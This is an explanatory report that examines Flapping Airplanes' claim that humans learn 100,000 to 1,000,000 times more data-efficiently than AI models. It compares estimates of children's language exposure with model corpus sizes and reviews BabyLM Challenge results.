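# Flapping Airplanes' claim that humans learn 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficiently than AI models

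## What Flapping Airplanes claims

Flapping Airplanes is an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco that works on one problem, the amount of data AI models need to learn. On its website, the lab estimates that humans are "100,000x-1,000,000x more sample efficient than existing models". The same line appears in *Flapping Airplanes*, an entry in the online encyclopedia IQ.wiki, and The Decoder's article *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* attributes the same range to the lab. The lab wants models that "think at the level of humans without ingesting half the internet".

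The argument behind the estimate is that people learn from far less data than AI models do, so a more data-efficient way of learning must exist. AI companies train their models on nearly all the text they can get. People see "at most a few billion text tokens by adulthood" and still exceed what the models can do, according to startups.gallery's *Flapping Airplanes*, a directory entry that appears to repeat the lab's description of itself.

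Sample efficiency and data efficiency both mean how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If one learner reaches a certain score on a reading test after 10 million words and another needs 10 billion, the first is 1,000 times more data-efficient on that test at that score. The ratio could be different on another test, and the lab does not name a test for its estimate. Each factor of ten is one order of magnitude, so the claimed gap is five to six orders of magnitude.

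### How a language model learns

The models are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Software splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a billion tokens is roughly 750 million words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large model has many billions of parameters. People often compare a parameter to a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, but the likeness is loose.

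Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions are useless. Training improves the predictions by lowering the loss, a number that measures the model's error. The usual loss for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is about 4.6 if that probability was one in a hundred, about 0.7 if it was one half, and zero if it was one. The training program averages the loss over a batch of text, then applies gradient descent, which means it calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss and shifts the parameter slightly that way. It then repeats the process with the next batch.

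The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training then teaches it particular skills and behaviour, such as answering questions helpfully or writing programs that run. Some post-training still works by copying examples, and some uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checking program or a human judge scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

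The lab objects to both stages of training, pretraining and reinforcement learning. The phrase "half the internet" refers to pretraining. On the day the lab launched, Aidan Smith, one of the founders, called today's reinforcement learning "shockingly inefficient" in an interview with TBPN, a live technology talk show. He complained that a model gets little general benefit from learning one task, so developers have to build a new practice environment for each task.

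### Founders, funding and the name

Smith founded the lab in late 2025 with the brothers Ben and Asher Spector. Ben Spector was a doctoral student at Stanford and had founded Prod, a start-up incubator that helped form companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Asher Spector has a Stanford doctorate in statistics and was a debating champion. Smith worked for three years at Neuralink, the brain-implant company, while still in college. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, the Sequoia investor David Cahn gives the brothers' ages as 25 and 26 and calls the company the "young person's AGI lab". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

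Flapping Airplanes launched publicly on 28 January 2026 with $180 million from the venture firms GV (owned by Alphabet, Google's parent), Sequoia and Index. Asher Spector told the show TBPN that day that the lab was about two months old, had eleven people and would spend the money mainly on computing. The hosts put the valuation at $1.5 billion.

Nine months later, on 21 October 2026, the company, which had no product on sale, announced another $1 billion in funding, led by Index and Lux Capital. Bloomberg reported a valuation of $6 billion, four times the earlier one, according to EconoTimes' *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion; Bloomberg Reports $6 Billion Valuation* (2026). *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists Sequoia, GV, Kleiner Perkins and the chip maker Nvidia among the investors.

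Cahn justifies the high price investors paid to back a lab with nothing to sell by arguing that AI developers have used up the internet's data, so data now limits progress more than computing power does. He wants the lab to pursue a research-first strategy, which places many bets over five to ten years, each with a low chance of working, rather than a compute-first strategy, which favours gains within a year or two. He also wants it to offer the independence of a doctoral programme with better pay. GV's *Better Wings* makes a similar case against "scale orthodoxy", its term for the belief that more computing power and more data will be enough to produce general intelligence. Index Ventures' *Taking Flight* comes closest to the lab's own reasoning. It argues that humans learn language and reasoning from a tiny fraction of the data that models consume, so models could be "orders of magnitude"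 more data-efficient than they are.

None of the three firms repeats the figure of 100,000 to 1,000,000 or offers a measurement of the gap. Much of what they wrote in January is about the founders. Index begins by saying that with some entrepreneurs "it doesn't matter what they're building", and Cahn opens in nearly the same way. The funding is therefore good evidence that experienced investors trust the founders and like the direction, but weak evidence for the number. By Cahn's account of research-first investing, a backer can think success unlikely and still consider the investment worthwhile.

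The name comes from a comparison with flight. Aircraft work very well without copying birds, and today's AI models likewise succeed while owing little to biology. Asher Spector told TBPN that the lab does not want to build a bird, since airplanes are already "fantastic", but that helping them flap their wings is the right metaphor for its work. In other words, the lab plans to borrow selectively from the brain without simulating it. Index also sees the name as a sign of a culture willing to question assumptions that others in the field accept.

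According to IQ.wiki, the lab's website offers to discuss the efficiency estimate with anyone who disputes it, and gives an email address beginning with "disagree" for that purpose. Such an invitation is unusual for a company's headline number, and it suggests that the founders regard the range as a rough estimate open to argument.

### The figure varies with what the founders are describing

The estimate seems rough, because the founders use other numbers too. Asher Spector told TBPN that businesses have found AI hard to adopt because teaching a model a new task takes "thousands of times more effort" than telling a person what to do. In the next sentence, he said that making a model "a million times more data efficient" would make it a million times easier to put into the economy.

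These statements describe different gaps. The website's range compares everything a model reads in training with everything a person reads or hears while growing up. The remark about thousands compares how a pretrained model and an adult learn one additional skill, and it counts effort, including engineers' time and the trouble of collecting examples, as well as data. Both figures could be correct, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and a company that wants to train a model on its own procedures will care much more about the gap for a new skill. Spector offered no argument that a million times more efficient means a million times easier to use, and the claim is best taken as enthusiasm, since data is only one of the things that make a new technology hard to adopt.

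He was more careful in predicting the lab's results, saying that even in the best case its models would probably not beat frontier models (the most capable ones at any given time) across the board. They would know fewer facts and would not have memorised all of Harry Potter. The original claim that people exceed AI capabilities likewise cannot be true of every ability. Someone who has read a few billion tokens recalls far less text than a model that has read trillions, so the ratio of the data each needs to reach the model's level of recall is undefined. The lab's estimate makes sense only for abilities that people and models share, such as using a language or learning to solve an unfamiliar kind of problem.

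Spector described training with "vastly less data and possibly more compute", and he slightly suspected that the resulting models would be larger than today's. He pointed out that the brain does much more computation than a current model for each word it takes in. A method could improve data efficiency while reducing computing efficiency, or the reverse.

By October the company was pitching chip efficiency as well as data efficiency. Spector told Bloomberg, in remarks that Stanciuc quotes, that the "basic thesis" is that "demand for AI is going to outpace chip and data supply". He said that getting 10 percent more performance out of each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable", and Smith said that the company had been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's graphics chips. In January, by contrast, Spector had defended radical research by arguing that a tenfold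 gain takes less computing to start working on than a 10 percent gain, because such a powerful idea should show clear signs of working in small experiments. The two positions are compatible, because better chip software saves money on every experiment. But a 10 percent gain in chip performance doesn't show whether a model can learn from a few billion tokens, so progress on chips would not support the original claim.

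### An older comparison

Others had noticed the gap before the lab existed. Frank (2023), in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, observed that humans learn new tasks from a few examples after far less exposure to language than even the smallest large language models get. By middle childhood, children can quickly master new games and devices. He proposed studying both kinds of intelligence by comparing the data efficiency of children and models. Cahn credits the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel with pressing the point in interviews with AI researchers.

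In *More learning, less data*, the machine-learning researcher Albert Gu argues, as the lab does, that because a model needs trillions of tokens and a person needs orders of magnitude fewer, there must be "a learning algorithm, objective function, architecture, or a combination thereof" that learns more efficiently than current models. (The objective function is the quantity that training optimizes, such as the loss; the architecture is the arrangement of a model's parts.) Flapping Airplanes added the estimate of 100,000 to 1,000,000 times and made acting on it the company's main purpose.

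### The premises of the thesis

The founders present their thesis as a single thought, but it rests on five premises, and each of them could fail while others held:

1. The gap in data efficiency between people and models is real and is as large as the lab estimates.
2. Unequal inputs do not explain the gap. It would remain after a fair count of what people receive through their senses and inherit through evolution.
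3. Current methods cannot close the gap simply by growing, with larger models and more computing.
4. Better learning methods can be found, and the human brain is the proof.
5. Closing the gap would matter greatly.

The exact size of the gap is the most quotable part of the thesis but probably the least important to the research. If the true factor were 1,000, the figure on the lab's website would be far too high, but the lab would have much the same reason to exist. The number does matter for how much improvement to expect, and the lab's own figures are hard to reconcile. A few billion tokens multiplied by a million is several quadrillion, an implausibly large amount of text for any model to have been trained on.

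An unfair count of inputs would weaken the claim more. A child who learns the word "cup" can usually see one, hold it and drop it, and a very long evolutionary history shaped the child's brain. If those advantages account for most of the difference, then people do not really learn from only a few billion tokens, and their success is little guide to how to learn from text alone. Comparisons of text are easy to confuse with comparisons of all sensory input. GV writes that the industry trains models on "more data than a human perceives in a lifetime", which includes everything the senses take in, whereas the lab's sentence is only about text.

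The premise about growth is a forecast. Spector told TBPN that training on the whole internet is necessary "for the existing technology that we have", and Cahn writes that "scale alone is not enough". Both statements could be true of the models of January 2026 but not of larger ones, if larger models learn more from each token. In that case the established companies, which have the most computing power, would narrow the gap without a new theory of learning.

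The appeal to the brain is an existence proof, in which one working example is enough to show that something is possible. It counts against the view that intelligence inherently requires trillions of tokens. It doesn't indicate how long finding a method will take, or whether the method would run at a tolerable cost on the chips that companies can buy. It also depends on the premise about inputs, because an adult brain demonstrates efficient learning only to the extent that its abilities were learned rather than inherited.

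One of TBPN's hosts said that a model that does not need the whole internet sounds good, but asked why it matters when anyone can download the internet. Spector replied that the lab might well train on all of it in the end. He cared more that people manage without it, which suggested to him that current methods are missing something. He then named robotics, scientific discovery and financial trading, where useful data is scarce and downloading more text does not supply it.

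## What the factor compares and how it is calculated

Nobody can check the lab's factor without an exact definition of data efficiency. Let D be the smallest amount of data with which a learner, beginning from a given starting point, reaches a given level of performance on a given test. The factor by which people are more data-efficient than a model is then

D(model) / D(human)

with the same test and the same level of performance on both sides.

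Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, defines sample efficiency more loosely, as how much data a learner must see in a domain "in order to operate fluently and competently". People can set the bar for fluency at different levels, and the factor can change greatly depending on which they choose. In a hypothetical example, a person scores 60 percent on a reading test after 10 million words and 80 percent after 50 million, while a model needs 1 billion words for the lower score and 5 trillion for the higher. The factor is then 100 at the lower score and 100,000 at the higher.

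The definition concerns how much data a learner needs. Published ratios instead divide the size of a model's training corpus, which is easier to find out, by the amount of language a typical person has encountered. This gives the right answer only if both learners reach the same level and neither received more data than it needed to get there.

### What the ratio depends on

Anyone who calculates the factor has to choose a level of performance, a unit of data, a starting point for each learner, and a rule for counting repeated or imagined experience.

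Whether the data is counted in words or tokens makes little difference to the factor, as long as both sides count language. At three quarters of a word per token, 210 million words are about 280 million tokens, so treating words as tokens overstates the factor by a third. Counting everything a person sees, hears and touches would change the human total far more.

The choice of starting point can change the factor by many orders of magnitude. An essay on the forum LessWrong argues that sample efficiency is "poorly defined without a specification of priors", meaning what a learner already assumes or knows before it meets the data. The same network can need far more data to learn a task when training starts from random parameters than when it starts from a pretrained model. Through in-context learning, a frontier model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt,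 perhaps a few dozen tokens, but only because it has already been pretrained on trillions of tokens.

*AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on Wellesley College's computer science site, applies the same reasoning to claims of progress. A method that reaches reasonable language ability without billions of tokens either started from a pretrained model, and so relied on that model's training data, or learned differently from today's language models. Only the second result would support the lab's thesis. People also have prior experience, since a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent sixteen years moving through the world. The lab's comparison counts the model's data from random parameters and the person's from birth.

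Repetition has a smaller effect. According to the LessWrong essay, training on the same text up to four times lowers the error on unseen text almost as much as training once on an equal total amount of new text. A developer who processed 36 trillion tokens might therefore have used only 9 trillion different ones. The factor would then be a quarter as large if D counts different tokens rather than every token processed.

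It is harder to decide how to count data that a learner makes for itself. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a kind of synthetic data generation, in which developers use computing power to find good attempts and then train the model on them. He writes that a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. Because the problem is the same each time, the model gets very little data from outside but an enormous amount of practice.

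### Computing power, energy and size

Data efficiency is easy to confuse with other kinds of efficiency. Compute efficiency measures how many arithmetic operations a learner needs to reach a given performance, energy efficiency measures how much energy it uses, and parameter efficiency measures how small the model can be. Data efficiency can improve without any gain in compute efficiency. For example, training a model with four passes over one trillion tokens uses a quarter of the data but as much computing as one pass over four trillion, and the resulting model is nearly as good.

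The brain needs very little data to learn, but if a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, the brain is also far larger than any current model. A company can work on one kind of efficiency without working on the others. Flourish, a start-up run by Thomas Reardon, was reportedly raising about $500 million in May 2026 for brain-inspired AI that uses less energy, according to Stanciuc. If it succeeds, AI would be cheaper to run, but models would still have to read as many tokens.

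### How much language a person takes in

Much of the evidence about young children comes from wearable recorders. A common one, LENA, fits in a vest pocket and records up to 16 hours of a child's day. Software labels each short stretch of sound by its dominant source and counts the words that adults speak to or near the child. It labels television separately, so the count leaves out some of the language a child hears.

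*Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis* (Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues, 2017) is based on 3,213 twelve-hour recordings of children between 2 and 48 months old. The LessWrong essay takes from this study a rate of a few million adult words a year. At that rate, a child would hear tens of millions of words by age 12. The figure people usually quote, 100 million words by age 12 or 13, is a generous rounding that the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge adopted for their contest, in which researchers train models on roughly as many words as a child encounters.

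Children hear very different amounts of speech. In *Growing Up in a Digital World*, a study of 84 two-year-olds, the children heard an average of 17,267 adult words a day, with a range of 4,228 to 34,418. Over 18 years, the average rate would give about 113 million words, and the lowest and highest rates would give about 28 million and 226 million. These are rough extrapolations, because the amount of speech people hear changes with age, and older children also read.

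Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day, 365 days a year and 18 years, that makes

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 = 210 million words,

which he rounds to 200 million tokens, making no distinction between words and tokens. The hourly rate is reasonable. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* reviews 13 studies of family homes, whose averages ran from 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour. Sixteen hours a day is more doubtful for a small child. It gives 32,000 words a day, close to the highest count among the 84 two-year-olds. But Patel includes reading, so his total is plausible for someone who reads a fair amount at school.

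In *How Many Words Do We Know?*, the psychologists Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016) estimated how many words three imaginary 20-year-olds would have encountered. The first gets all language from conversation. An earlier study, in which students wore microphones that recorded 30 seconds out of every 13 minutes, suggested that each spoke about 16,000 words a day. Brysbaert and colleagues assumed that people hear as many words as they speak, which gives a total of 234 million by age 20, including 117 million heard. The second watches the television channel BBC1 whenever it is on the air and reaches 545 million. The third reads 300 words a minute for 16 hours a day from birth and reaches 2.1 billion.

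That last total is equivalent to about 2.8 billion tokens, very close to the ceiling of "at most a few billion" in the lab's description on startups.gallery. A person could reach that ceiling only by reading at top speed through every waking hour since birth.

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives more realistic bounds. Its upper bound for speech is about a million words a month, or roughly 200 million by age 20. Reading two or three books a week for much of 10 to 15 years might bring the total to 400 million. Children who grow up with little language around them hear perhaps 100,000 words a month, which comes to only about 30 million by age 20 if they don't read. Such a child can still learn the rules of a new board game at school, so the low total is fair to use for that ability, though less so for writing a legal brief.

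*AI Learning Efficiency* gives a deliberately high count of 105 million words by age 4. At the same rate, the total would be about 470 million by age 18, still far below the lab's upper limit of a few billion. A total between 100 and 400 million words seems reasonable for most adults, and the lab's figure is about ten times too high for anyone but the hypothetical full-time reader.

### How much text a model takes in

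Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, so the most reliable figures are for models whose developers publish them. The LessWrong essay lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Patel estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He doesn't give a source for the upper end, which is at least several times larger than the largest corpus on the essay's list.

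The table divides three of these amounts by five estimates of human exposure. It follows Patel in counting each word as one token. Converting words to tokens properly would lower every factor by a quarter, except in the bottom row, where the lab's figure is already in tokens.

| Human exposure | Model reads 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3.1) | Model reads 36 trillion tokens (Qwen 3) | Model reads 200 trillion tokens (within Patel's range) |
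|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million: little speech, no reading, to age 20 (Frank) | 500,000 | 1,200,000 | 6,700,000 |
| 100 million: usual figure for age 12 | 150,000 | 360,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 200 million: to adulthood (Patel) | 75,000 | 180,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 400 million: keen reader, to age 20 (Frank) | 37,500 | 90,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 billion: the lab's ceiling, "a few billion" | 5,000 | 12,000 | 67,000 |

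If a person takes in 200 million tokens and a model trains on 36 trillion, the factor is 180,000, which is within the lab's range. If the person takes in 3 billion tokens, the lab's own upper limit, the factor falls to 12,000. That is about four orders of magnitude, while the lab claims five to six. The model would have to train on 300 trillion tokens for the factor to reach 100,000 at that limit.

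The lab has not shown how it calculated its range, but Patel's numbers produce the same one. Dividing 20 trillion by 200 million gives 100,000, and dividing 200 trillion by 200 million gives a million. On this reading, the lower end of the range assumes only a person with an ordinary upbringing and a corpus as large as some that developers have disclosed. The upper end assumes either a corpus about five times larger than any on the essay's list or a person who has been exposed to very little language. For someone who heard only 30 million words, or 40 million tokens, the factor against Qwen 3 would be 900,000.

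So 100,000 is a defensible estimate for the ratio of text, while a million requires extreme assumptions. Patel's figures vary almost as much as those in the table. He calls the difference in text "close to a million fold", but later in the same essay says people are "thousands to millions of times" more sample-efficient.

Errors of a factor of ten are common in this literature, and the two below make the gap look smaller than it is. The LessWrong essay says that 100 million words is "roughly four orders of magnitude" below a frontier corpus, but the corpora it lists are 150,000 to 400,000 times larger, which is more than five. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes a training set of over a trillion words as 1,000 times what an average 13-year-old has experienced. If the 13-year-old has experienced 100 million words, the ratio is more than 10,000.

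The ratio also changes over time for reasons unrelated to how well models learn. Frank puts the training set of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 500 billion tokens. Dividing that by Patel's 200 million gives a factor of 2,500, and the factor for Qwen 3 is 72 times larger. It grew because developers had more text and computing power and used both to build better models, not because learning algorithms got worse. As the LessWrong essay points out, internet text is so plentiful that it has usually made more sense to add new text than to have models learn more from each page. The size of a corpus therefore reflects how much data a developer chose to use, which may be well above what the model needed to reach a particular level.

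Core Automation, a lab founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, has a more modest goal of building models that need 100 times less data, according to The Decoder. By the table's figures, a model that matched Qwen 3 with a hundredth of its training data would still train on 360 billion tokens, or 1,800 times Patel's estimate for a person.

### Predicting the next token

The factor is hardest to interpret when the two learners cannot reach the same level of performance. The most awkward example is next-token prediction, the task developers use to pretrain language models. Buck, Fabien and Lawrence compared people and models on this task in *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022). Players saw the beginning of a random web document and guessed one token at a time, seeing the correct token after each guess. They were staff and advisers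 of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, or members of a Facebook group who earned $30 an hour.

Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29 percent right. GPT-3 got 49 percent right on the same texts. A much smaller model, with 125 million parameters, scored higher than all but one person, who had made only 70 guesses. Practice did not seem to help much, since the seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens scored between 26 and 32 percent.

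Since a model learns to assign probabilities rather than make a single best guess, Buck and colleagues ran another test, in which people saw two candidate tokens and judged how likely each was to be the real one. From 1,640 such comparisons, the researchers estimated that people would have a higher loss than a two-layer toy model. This result is weaker evidence than the simple guessing game, because players could choose from only 11 probability ratios, some found the scoring confusing, and people are generally poor at putting numbers on their uncertainty. The mathematician Claude Shannon had estimated in 1950 that people predict English text much better than this, though he used a different text and only two subjects.

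Setting the target at either 49 or 29 percent correct doesn't produce a factor anywhere near 100,000. At 49 percent, no amount of reading appears to get a person to the target, so D(human) is infinite or undefined, and the model is the more data-efficient learner on this test. At 29 percent, even a small model passes the target, so the data needed is at most the modest corpus that small model was trained on.

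A defender of the lab could fairly reply that nobody needs to predict web text token by token. Buck and colleagues explain that the task partly involves guessing sentence structure and word choice, which is of little use in most applications. A person who writes a good paragraph has to find only one sensible way to continue, while a model that predicts text has to weigh all of them. The result therefore shows that loss is the wrong scale for comparing models with people, not that GPT-3 understood more than its human competitors. A scaling law may predict how much data a model needs to reach a certain loss, but no known loss corresponds to thinking as well as an adult.

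### Games a program plays against itself

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, raises a different difficulty. It learned board games such as chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes puts the number of self-play games at 40 million.

A strong human player who played ten games a day for twenty years would have played 73,000 games. AlphaZero needed about 550 times as many if every game counts as data, and none if only games from outside the program count. Byrnes considers a version in between, in which a program learns the rules from 100 games with an external simulator and plays the other 39,999,900 "in its head". Counting only the external games, the human player needed 730 times as many as that program.

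Byrnes thinks the 40 million games remain important to understanding such a system, no matter how many of them are imaginary, because imagining an experience takes people time. Someone who plays through a chess position mentally, or goes over yesterday's conversation, is hardly attending to anything else, so replay takes the place of sensory experience instead of adding to it. Another participant in the discussion asked whether people might run most of their mental simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, in which case the human total would also need to rise substantially. Byrnes found this implausible, but neither offered a measurement.

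The choice matters just as much when people have supplied some of the data. For AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, the LessWrong essay counts 971,000 human games of about ten minutes each, or roughly 18 years of play. It then estimates 13,300 years of self-play from the program's training speed. AlphaStar trained on each new experience twice, so counting every pass would double the self-play figure. A person can become competitive in well under a year, though that is a lower standard than the Grandmaster league AlphaStar reached. The factor is therefore above 18 without self-play and above 13,300 with it.

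Both ways of counting are legitimate, but they suit different questions. A company that lacks recordings of robots at work cares about the data it has to collect from outside, and would gladly use a program that learned from 100 real examples and a billion imaginary ones. Someone who wants to know whether the brain learns by a better method needs to count all the practice that both the brain and the model get. The lab relies on both ideas, because it expects to be useful where data is scarce and also treats people as proof that better learning is possible. A model that learned from little text only by generating vast amounts of its own would be useful where data is scarce, but it would be much weaker evidence that a better way of learning is possible.

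### Whether both learners end up equally capable

The calculation in the table divides the two amounts of data, which assumes that the adult and the trained model are equally capable. If the model is less capable, the resulting factor is too small, because the model would need more text to match the adult. If the model is more capable, the factor is too large, because part of the model's training text went toward abilities the adult doesn't have.

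The lab's description assumes that people are ahead of today's models, which suggests the best defence of its range. The ceiling of a few billion tokens gives a factor of only about 12,000, but if today's models would need ten or a hundred times more data to match a person, the true factor would be about 100,000 or a million. Nobody has measured how much more data they would need. For an ability that models never acquire from text, the amount might be infinite, which would make any factor defensible.

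There is at least as much to say on the other side, because a model learns far more broadly than a person. Patel notes that no human life is long enough for the quantity and breadth of training a model goes through. A single model can write in many languages and answer questions about medicine, law and programming, and in 2026 models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. A corpus of 36 trillion tokens contains as much language as 180,000 people take in while growing up. Suppose a model had acquired the knowledge of 1,000 people with different languages and professions. Together those people would have taken in 200 billion tokens, and the factor would fall from 180,000 to 180. This overstates the model's efficiency, since the 1,000 people all learned many of the same things and the calculation counts that shared learning 1,000 times. Still, it shows how strongly the headline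 figure depends on ignoring the difference in breadth.

Breadth would explain the whole gap only if a model trained without text about the languages and professions an ordinary person never learns could still acquire all its other abilities. But language models may need some of that variety to learn even common abilities.

Frank adds that researchers often give the two learners different tests. Models face complex reasoning problems, while children get simple tasks with plenty of help, usually with pictures or objects that a text-only model cannot use. He expects a gap to remain even under equal testing, because adults pass most of the tests that researchers set for models after far less exposure to language than models get. He favours giving different models the same child-sized amount of text and testing what they can do. This avoids dividing by an amount of data that may not exist, and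 it gives a usable result even when a model never reaches the human level.

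## What models learn from as many words as a child hears

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual open contest that began in 2023, tests the lab's first premise more directly by limiting models' training text to about as many words as a child hears. Some participants want cheaper training methods that need less text, and others are cognitive scientists who want models realistic enough to test theories of how children learn language.

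### How the contest works

Entrants in the BabyLM challenge train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The organisers supply a corpus for each category, but entrants may use other text within the same word limit. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger corpus contains 28.4 million words from CHILDES, an archive of conversations with young children, plus children's books, film subtitles, adult conversation and Wikipedia articles in simple English.

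In the first two rounds, teams could train a model on its corpus any number of times. Since 2025 the organisers have limited training to 1 billion words in the larger category and 100 million in the smaller, counting repetitions, which usually allows ten passes through the corpus. Choshen and colleagues explain that well-equipped teams had gained an advantage by training for longer, and that children do not hear every sentence hundreds of times. The organisers do not limit computing itself, partly because entries probably use no more of it than a child's brain does.

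Even ten passes over the training text may give a model too much exposure for a fair comparison with a child. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point out in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that a child hears each sentence once, while a model that reads 100 million words ten times has read a billion words. The organisers had argued that people can return to remembered conversations, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for treating memories as equivalent to rereading. The dispute over AlphaZero's games against itself is likewise about what to count as training data.

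The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other contains a small error, as in "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. Individual people score close to 90 percent, and the pooled judgement of 20 people scores 96 percent.

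EWoK applies the same method to everyday knowledge, using plausible and implausible continuations of a situation. GLUE covers language understanding, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, and each model gets extra training on examples of a task before being tested on it. Other tests measure how closely a model resembles people, for example whether readers spend longer on words to which the model assigns a low probability. The organisers also announce hidden tests shortly before the deadline, to detect models that entrants have tuned too closely to the public ones. In 2026 they added part of Global PIQA, according to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026).

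### Four rounds of results

The 2023 round drew more than 30 entries. The winner, ELC-BERT, scored 80 percent on BLiMP after training on 10 million words. Each of its layers can draw on all the earlier layers instead of only the one before. Like most of the strongest entries since, it learned by filling in hidden words, which lets a model use the text on both sides of a gap. Another successful team made extra training examples by recombining sentences from the official corpus, which The Transmitter describes as feeling "a bit like cheating" but within the rules.

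GPT-BERT won the 2024 BabyLM Challenge by training one model both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next token. It scored 81 percent on BLiMP from 10 million words and 86 percent from 100 million, the best results in Bazin and colleagues' review. Only a third of its training text came from the official corpus. The rest was educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-like passages written by a larger language model. That larger model was trained on far more words than any child hears, and those words aren't included in GPT-BERT's count. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that scores across that year's 31 entries rose strongly with the amount of computing.

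In 2025, the first year with a limit on repetition, no entry in the larger category beat GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained under the new limit as a baseline. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best version of GPT-BERT averaged 63.0 across the language tasks, while the winning entry averaged 58.4. The winner was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text after a varying share of the words has been hidden. In the smaller category, the winner trained most on the words that were hardest for it to predict, and it averaged 58.3, against 57.3 for the best GPT-BERT. More computing no longer clearly brought higher scores in either category.

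For 2026 the organisers added a category that mixes English, Dutch and Chinese. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) describes an entry that processes the relations between words separately from the words themselves. It ranked sixth of 55 in the 100-million-word category when the paper was written. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a 12-million-parameter model in the smaller category that scored 71.2 percent on BLiMP. A GPT-BERT baseline two and a half times its size scored 71.7 percent, and GPT-2, an older OpenAI design that the organisers use as a simple baseline, scored 65.2 percent.

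These scores are well below the 81 percent that GPT-BERT reached in 2024 from the same number of words. Part of GPT-BERT's apparent data efficiency came from a better, carefully chosen mix of text and from having no limit on how many times it could train on that text.

### Good grammar, little knowledge

The table shows how unevenly models learn from these budgets.

| Test | Training words | Model | Score | Guessing |
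|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP: common grammar | 100 million | GPT-BERT, 2024 | 86% | 50% |
| BLiMP: common grammar | 10 million | GPT-BERT, 2024 | 81% | 50% |
| PoSH-Bench: harder grammar | 10 million | GPT-2 | 65% | 50% |
| EWoK: everyday knowledge | 100 million | Highest 2026 entry when Brasoveanu and colleagues wrote | 59.5% | 50% |
| EWoK: everyday knowledge | 10 million | GPT-2, 2026 | 50.6% | 50% |
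| COMPS: properties of things | 10 million | GPT-2, 2026 | 51.8% | 50% |
| Entity tracking: what is in which box | 10 million | GPT-2, 2026 | 19.1% | 20% |

As many words as a child hears are nearly enough for a model to learn common grammar. Some 2025 entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that was trained on vastly more text. Most of the learning happens early. Bazin and colleagues observe that going from 10 million to 100 million words helps less than one might expect, and that it does little for the constructions a model handled poorly at 10 million.

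PoSH-Bench focuses on constructions that linguists cite when they argue that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar. One is the yes-or-no question. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. Children learn this early. GPT-2 models scored barely above chance on such questions, whether trained on 10 million or 50 million words. In an earlier experiment that Bazin and colleagues review, models trained only on conversations with children also failed to follow the main-clause rule.

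The models' everyday knowledge is weaker still. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a French model trained on 100 million words. Its EWoK score stayed between 49.9 and 51.0 percent, about chance, whether its developers added Wikipedia text, added dictionary definitions or had it look up relevant passages during the test. The English entry scored 59.5 percent, which is above chance but not by much. EWoK and entity tracking are also less reliable tests than BLiMP. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats them as supplementary because their results look noisy.

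Models of this scale also lack in-context learning, so the organisers gave up a plan to use prompts instead of extra training for the GLUE tasks. Even with the extra training, the 2025 entries scored below both people and the large Llama model on GLUE. Another 2025 study tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million but fell well short of children, especially at judging whether someone had said too much or too little.

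### Whether childlike material helps

Training on speech to children has inconsistent effects on models, even though children learn well from it. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES got the same BLiMP score as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia, though in another experiment a mixture made up mostly of speech beat Wikipedia. The winner of the smaller category in 2025 used no speech to children. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children learn in different ways, because a model that learned as children do should benefit from the conditions children learn in.

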